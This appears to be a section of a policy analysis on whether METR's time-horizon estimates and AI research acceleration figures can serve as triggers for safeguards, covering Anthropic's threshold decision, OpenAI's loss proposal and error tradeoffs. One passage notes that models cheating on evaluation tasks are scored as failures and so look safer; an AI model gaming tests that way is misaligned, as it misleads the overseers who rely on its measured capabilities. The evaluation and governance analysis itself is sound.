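The ceiling argument became harder to make as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold at the time, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its safety case would not rest on those assessments alone.

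METR then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its own AI research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR pointed readers to its own time-horizon estimates in a footnote. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk, METR found, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

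In June 2026, METR reached its conclusion on GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable time horizon for the model. It used the long-term trend in earlier models' time horizons instead, so its conclusion still depended indirectly on the measure.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A major safety decision in late 2026 depended on the speed of AI progress. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models.

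The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, for its overall judgement.

Both ranges include Anthropic's threshold of 2. The table applies them to the company's example, in which a year of baseline progress brings a ninefold gain. The table assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of that gain.

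| Pace compared with the baseline | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17-fold |
| 1.5 times | 27-fold |
| 1.9 times | 65-fold |
| 2 times (Anthropic's threshold) | 81-fold |
| 2.8 times | 470-fold |
| 3 times | 729-fold |

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. He thinks one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

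METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to the use of AI in research. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the baseline pace, and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. That would probably satisfy the causal part of Anthropic's test, which requires AI to be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it.

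Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she stresses that this is her own opinion and that she did not work on the study or see the unredacted version. She also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress.

In Anthropic's example, computing power still triples each year, so an 81-fold gain in one year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour.

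Cotra estimates that algorithms improve two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model reported a similar figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. But those reports came from informal polls and interviews, and are hard to interpret for the reasons METR gave when it criticised Anthropic's earlier survey.

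Outsiders cannot fully check the study, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

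### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic's position changed within three months. The best available account is *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author. It quotes the company's filings for its stock market listing. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version.

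METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to show whether they had, because the later estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

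According to Zinner, Anthropic then warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in a further filing that it had met it. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a safety document published on 9 November, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

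The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But outsiders can't easily check the decision, because the filing, as Zinner points out, does not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour more systematically. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers models above the threshold. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that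 catastrophic risk is contained.

### OpenAI's proposal to compare pretraining loss

Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of progress that involves neither tasks nor human times. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity and measures it on text it kept out of training.

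thezvi quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and that he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a typical probability of 47% for the correct next piece, and 0.69 to 50%. Small changes in the loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do, and Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will come next.

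Pretraining loss needs no human baselines, success threshold or longer tasks as models improve, but it captures only gains from pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Over the same period, the 50% horizon rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours. A safety limit on pretraining loss would have missed almost all of that improvement.

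Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because models divide text into pieces differently and the score depends on the test text. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It could compare the two directly only because its model divides text the same way and it had access to OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies might need to report loss per byte instead, and said they would need different test sets.

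## Can a safeguard trigger rest on a figure this sensitive?

None of the frameworks in use sets a threshold in hours, but a company or regulator could adopt one. Such a rule might require a developer to tighten security or hold back a release once a model's 50% horizon passes 24 hours. An error in the estimate could then decide whether the safeguard is triggered, but only if the model is close to the threshold.

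### Firing too early and firing too late

A trigger fires too early if it imposes safeguards on a model whose true horizon is still below the set limit. This mostly harms the developer, which postpones a product, moves engineers to security work and may lose customers to a rival. It also harms customers who would have used the model safely, including security teams that want to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

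A trigger fires too late if the model has already reached the capability level that requires safeguards and they are not in place. Most of the resulting harm falls on people outside the company, such as the owners of a computer system that someone attacks with the model's help. In the loss-of-control scenarios that METR studies, the harm could affect everyone.

The developer therefore has a reason to settle doubtful choices in favour of a lower horizon, and it controls access to the model before release.

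How much doubt should be enough to act depends on the ratio of the two costs. Let p be the probability that the true horizon is above the line, and r the cost of a late trigger divided by the cost of an early one. Acting is cheaper on average when

p > 1/(1 + r)

If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the developer should act when p passes 50%. If triggering too late is four times as bad as triggering too early, it should act when p passes 20%. A rule that only compares METR's published figure with a line treats the two errors as about equally bad, whether or not its writers intended that.

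### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.6

This calculation is illustrative, and its trigger lines are invented. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 12 hours. Even on that scale, the interval extends further above 12 hours than below it, so the two halves of the curve need different standard deviations. The ends of a 95% interval lie 1.96 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation is ln(66/12)/1.96 ≈ 0.87 above 12 hours and ln(12/5)/1.96 ≈ 0.45 below it.

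A 24-hour line is ln(24/12)/0.87 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, so about 21% of the curve lies above it. An 8-hour line is about 0.91 standard deviations below the middle, so about 18% lies below it.

| Trigger line | Does the published 12 hours fire it? | Chance that this outcome is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | yes | about 1% |
| 8 hours | yes | about 18% |
| 16 hours | no | about 37% |
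| 24 hours | no | about 21% |
| 40 hours | no | about 8% |

If the line is set at 24 hours, a regulator who thinks triggering late is four times as bad as triggering early should act on Opus 4.6, because the 21% probability that it is over the line is just above the 20% needed. A regulator who thinks triggering early is four times as bad as triggering late would need a probability of 80%, and would act only if the line were at about 8.2 hours or lower.

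These probabilities cover only the uncertainty in METR's interval. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which alone reverses the outcome at the 8-hour threshold. Switching to the 80% horizon, about 1 hour 10 minutes, reverses it by a much wider margin. A rule based on the 80% horizon would presumably use a lower threshold, but "8 hours" is not usable as a threshold until the rule also specifies the success rate and the tasks.

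Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the figure for Opus 4.6, then 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. If the trigger were set at 16 hours, that one task could have decided whether the model crossed it.

The doubt is temporary because horizons keep growing. The range from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings. At METR's November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, measurement error would leave it unclear for about 13 months whether the best models had passed a given trigger level. Under the older rule of thumb, an error of a factor of two each way, that period would be about seven months.

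### The case against

METR's March note found that most reasonable variations in the method lower the 50% horizons of recent models. That is a problem for a rule with legal force, because a developer whose model measured 12 hours could honestly cite METR's own calculations to argue for 5 hours 20 minutes. Its opponents could cite 66 hours, the upper end of the same model's interval.

The suite also runs short of hard enough tasks when the result matters most, because a useful trigger has to be somewhat above what the best models can already do. TH2's longer tasks give some help, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

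Timing is another weakness. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It warns that publication can come significantly later than the start of measurement, and that its figures are not a complete record of the most capable models. A trigger that relied on this chart would usually fire after release, or not at all if METR skipped the model. It would also miss models that a company uses only internally. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the edited script of a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public had seen. A developer that uses such a model for its own research could pass the trigger's threshold while METR's chart still shows the developer's previous model below it.

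More broadly, critics complain that the figure measures the wrong thing. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, although people worried about one have used it as evidence. Witkin goes further and argues that it is almost no help in predicting whether such scenarios will happen.

He also thinks many tasks may have leaked into training data. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. The HCAST paper listed 11 of those 35 as having public solutions and another 10 as public tasks without public solutions. If models had memorised such tasks, a trigger would fire too early. METR's private-task check suggests the effect is small for most models, but the check covers only the tasks METR itself counts as public.

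Nobody has shown what time horizon makes a model dangerous, so the threshold is uncertain too. Anthropic abandoned its original 2-to-8-hour threshold because it came to think the threshold was in the wrong place, and measuring the horizon better would not have prevented that mistake.

METR's standard scoring rule counts runs with detected cheating as failures, so a model that cheats more often would look safer, even though cheating is one of the behaviours the safeguards are meant to contain. Under this rule, a 24-hour trigger would not have fired for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have under either of the other two ways of treating those runs.

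### The case for

METR's note on the measure's limits accepts that individual estimates are imprecise, but argues that even rough estimates can reveal the rate of improvement because measured horizons cover several orders of magnitude. That wide range also helps a trigger. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours differ by a factor of about 200, while the typical error has been about a factor of two each way. With that error, a model whose measured horizon is a third of the trigger line has about a 0.1% chance of having a true horizon above it. The figure is therefore good at showing that a model is nowhere near the line, which is how METR used it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but poor at deciding close cases.

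The trend is also steadier than any one model's figure. A regulator could use it to estimate roughly when models will reach the trigger level and have the safeguards ready, even if it can't tell which release will get there first. Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should choose this chart, though he accepts that no benchmark translates perfectly into real-world impact. His argument supports using the chart to see the direction of progress more than using it to trigger a legal duty.

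A scale based on human time also avoids a weakness of many company frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises them for judging a new model mainly against existing AI systems. Each model may then look only slightly riskier than the last, and people may gradually accept a level of risk they would once have rejected. The time a person needs for a task does not change when a stronger model comes out, provided that METR keeps timing the same kind of people without AI help.

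The alternatives may be no more precise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold for automated AI research based on increases in the rate of AI progress, in line with the thresholds companies already use. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and the company's threshold was 2. The method used above for Opus 4.6 gives about a 40% chance that the true rate was over the threshold, which is closer to 50% than the chance that the horizon was over 24 hours.

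The interval for the rate of progress is also wider than the distance between 1, which means no acceleration, and the threshold of 2. By comparison, the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon covers 3.7 of the 8.7 doublings between GPT-4's horizon and a 24-hour threshold.

Outsiders can also check horizons more easily. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which independent researchers used to find the flat stretch in task difficulty and test the effect of failed baselines. By contrast, METR's study of Anthropic contains redactions, and Rodriguez reports that METR admitted the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

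A developer can measure training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, much more exactly than either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and an earlier US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. But both thresholds are only proxies for risk, and they have little measurement error because they don't require measuring what the model can do, which is harder.

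### How the repairs change the outcome for Opus 4.6

Several changes to the rule could make a horizon trigger more dependable. The table applies some of them to Opus 4.6, using the same invented lines of 8 and 24 hours. The last row sets the 80% line at a fifth of the 50% line, the ratio METR's average slope implies.

| Rule | Figure for Opus 4.6 | 8-hour line | 24-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the published estimate | 11 h 59 min | fires | does not fire |
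| Use the upper end of the 95% interval | 66 h | fires | fires |
| Use the value with a 20% chance of being exceeded | about 25 h | fires | fires |
| Act one doubling early (4 and 12 hours) | 11 h 59 min | fires | misses by one minute |
| Act two doublings early (2 and 6 hours) | 11 h 59 min | fires | fires |
| Require the 50% and 80% horizons to agree | 11 h 59 min and about 1 h 10 min | does not fire | does not fire |

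### Acting on the upper end of the interval

The upper end of a 95% interval has only a 2.5% chance of being too low, so acting on it protects strongly against a late trigger. By the formula for p, though, acting on a 2.5% chance makes sense only if a late trigger is at least 39 times as bad as an early one. That may be right when the risk is a catastrophe, but it is hard to defend for a modest harm. A regulator could choose another point on the curve, such as the 25 hours in the table, which corresponds to a ratio of four.

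An advantage of the rule is that it gives developers a reason to pay for a better test rather than argue about the old one. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from about 21 hours to about 12, which would have taken it below a 16-hour trigger.

Basing the trigger on the upper end of the interval stops working once a model saturates the task suite. With the disputed runs left out, the upper end for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11,400 hours, which would set off the trigger at any limit anyone might choose. The interval also leaves out errors shared by all the human times, so its upper end may still be too low.

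### Building in a margin

Setting the trigger a fixed number of doublings below the time horizon at which safeguards are needed allows for both measurement error and preparation time. If safeguards must be in place when the time horizon reaches 40 hours and take six months to build, preparation accounts for 1.7 doublings at 3.6 months per doubling. Allowing for an error as large as the upper half of the Opus 4.6 interval, a factor of 5.5, adds another 2.5 doublings. Together, these margins put the trigger at about 2.3 hours.

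That was GPT-5's horizon on TH1 in August 2025. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra appeared 15 months later, so the margin would have given enough warning. But every leading model in between would have been burdened with safeguards against a danger still several doublings away. The margin also gives less warning if progress speeds up, because 4.1 doublings take 15 months at 3.6 months each but only a year at 89 days each.

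A margin works only if a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale of AI capability exists. AI progress has no unit that always means the same amount of extra ability, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. For example, in the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement can produce several doublings.

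This objection matters less for a plain trigger, which only requires ranking models correctly around one cutoff. But even the ranking can change with the success rate used, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Fixing the method in advance

If a rule specifies the task suite, the scoring rule and the curve before anyone tests the model, nobody can choose a method after seeing which one gives a convenient result. This removes the argument about 5 hours 20 minutes. It would also force a decision about cheating in advance, when no company has a release at stake.

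Freezing the method also keeps its mistakes in place. Under the one-doubling margin in the table, Opus 4.6 would have crossed the 12-hour line with its original figure of 14 hours 30 minutes, but it fell one minute short after METR removed the faulty penalty term in March 2026. A frozen method would have kept the original figure, and the trigger would have fired because of a known error.

A frozen suite also goes out of date. If a rule had named TH1 in 2025, it would have relied on 14 long tasks to judge 2026 models. The longer a suite stays in use, the more likely its tasks are to leak, and the more a developer gains from training on similar tasks.

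If the task suite were updated but the trigger stayed at the same number of hours, the trigger would correspond to a different level of capability. Across the five newer models that METR measured on both suites, horizons were on average about 1.23 times as long on TH1.1 as on TH1. An 8-hour trigger on TH1 would therefore become about 9.8 hours on TH1.1. But the ratios for the five models ranged from 1.07 to 1.55, so the converted trigger could be anywhere from 8.6 to 12.4 hours. Opus 4.6, at just under 12 hours, would be above the trigger at the low end of that range and below it at the high end.

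*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that AI forecasters use, treats this as a general problem. It found that new versions of benchmarks did not always preserve the old scale and that testing procedures changed. It argues that a forecast date means something only if the stated uncertainty includes changes in the measuring instrument. For a trigger, this means testing the same models on the old and new suites, as METR did in January, and adding the spread in the ratios between the two results to the error range. Developers would have to keep old models available, but OpenAI had already retired one version of GPT-4 by the time METR changed its testing software.

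### Requiring the 50% and 80% horizons to agree

Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so requiring them to agree doesn't provide an independent check. A mistake in the human times moves both by the same factor, so their agreement can't reveal it. If METR switched to one slope for all models, the second test would add nothing.

With separate slopes, failures on easy tasks push the two horizons apart, so the second test can catch a fit that those failures may have distorted. This is why Opus 4.6 fails the joint test at the 8-hour line. With a common slope, its figures of about 8.4 hours and 1 hour 36 minutes would both just pass.

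A rule that requires both the 50% and 80% horizons to cross their lines will trigger late more often. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models, so such a rule might not have triggered. It could even stop triggering when a model improves, because better results on very long tasks can shorten the 80% horizon. A regulator worried about late triggers should act when either horizon crosses its line and look more closely when the two disagree.

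### Using the horizon only to start an assessment

A trigger can lead to an investigation instead of safeguards, as Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint did. An unnecessary investigation takes staff time and causes some delay, but it does much less harm than withholding a product, so the line can be low enough to make a late trigger unlikely. If missing a needed investigation would be 20 times as harmful as running an unnecessary one, a regulator should investigate once there is about a 5% probability that a model's time horizon is above the line. For Opus 4.6, that means investigating if the line is at or below about 51 hours.

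This fix suits the figure's strengths, but the hard decision then depends on the assessment. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's acceleration, and its estimate was still too close to the threshold to determine whether it had been crossed.

The low line also stops being informative once every new leading model is above it. A rule could instead require a new assessment each time the best horizon doubles, which at 3.6 months per doubling means about every 16 weeks. If each assessment took 11 weeks, a team would spend about two thirds of its time on a single company, and METR has only about 30 staff. Assessments would have to be shorter, or there would have to be far more evaluators.

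### Pairing the horizon with other measures

A second measure helps most if its errors differ from the time horizon's. Suppose two independent tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and flag a harmless one 20% of the time. If either test can set off the trigger, the trigger misses 4% of dangerous models but flags 36% of harmless ones. If both tests must flag a model, the trigger misses 36% of dangerous models and flags 4% of harmless ones. Adding a measure reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless the trigger is based on a weighted combination of the results.

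*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities through stated probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. A simple version could begin with the 21% chance that Opus 4.6 is above 24 hours. If 60% of models above the line pass a second test, and 20% of models below it do, a pass raises the chance to about 44% and a failure lowers it to about 12%. A regulator could then compare that probability with 1/(1 + r). The method's weak point is that experts would often have to estimate the 60% and the 20%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* faces the same difficulty, and separates the inputs that outside data support from those that still need expert estimates.

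A pass adds much less if the second test is another coding benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. It found no similar acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, although there was only a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. Three software measures that rise together may therefore reflect the same kind of training, and their agreement is weak evidence of progress on work that is harder to check.

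Success on researchers' own requests is a better measure to use alongside the time horizon, because those requests include the unclear instructions and faulty tools that METR's suite leaves out. Even then, TechRadar notes, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. But only the company can collect these data, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. A trigger that used them would need a legal duty to report them and outside access to check how the company classified its tasks.

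METR's expenditure horizon so far covers only one contest, and from a threshold of $5,000 a regulator would have learned only that none of the six models tested had reached it. OpenAI's pretraining loss is another candidate for the trigger, but it may not follow a model's usefulness. In *AI #197*, an edition of his newsletter, Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. If he is right, the same release can score higher on a measure of intelligence and lower on a measure of useful work. A rule that combines the two has to specify in advance which one counts for the danger it is meant to prevent.
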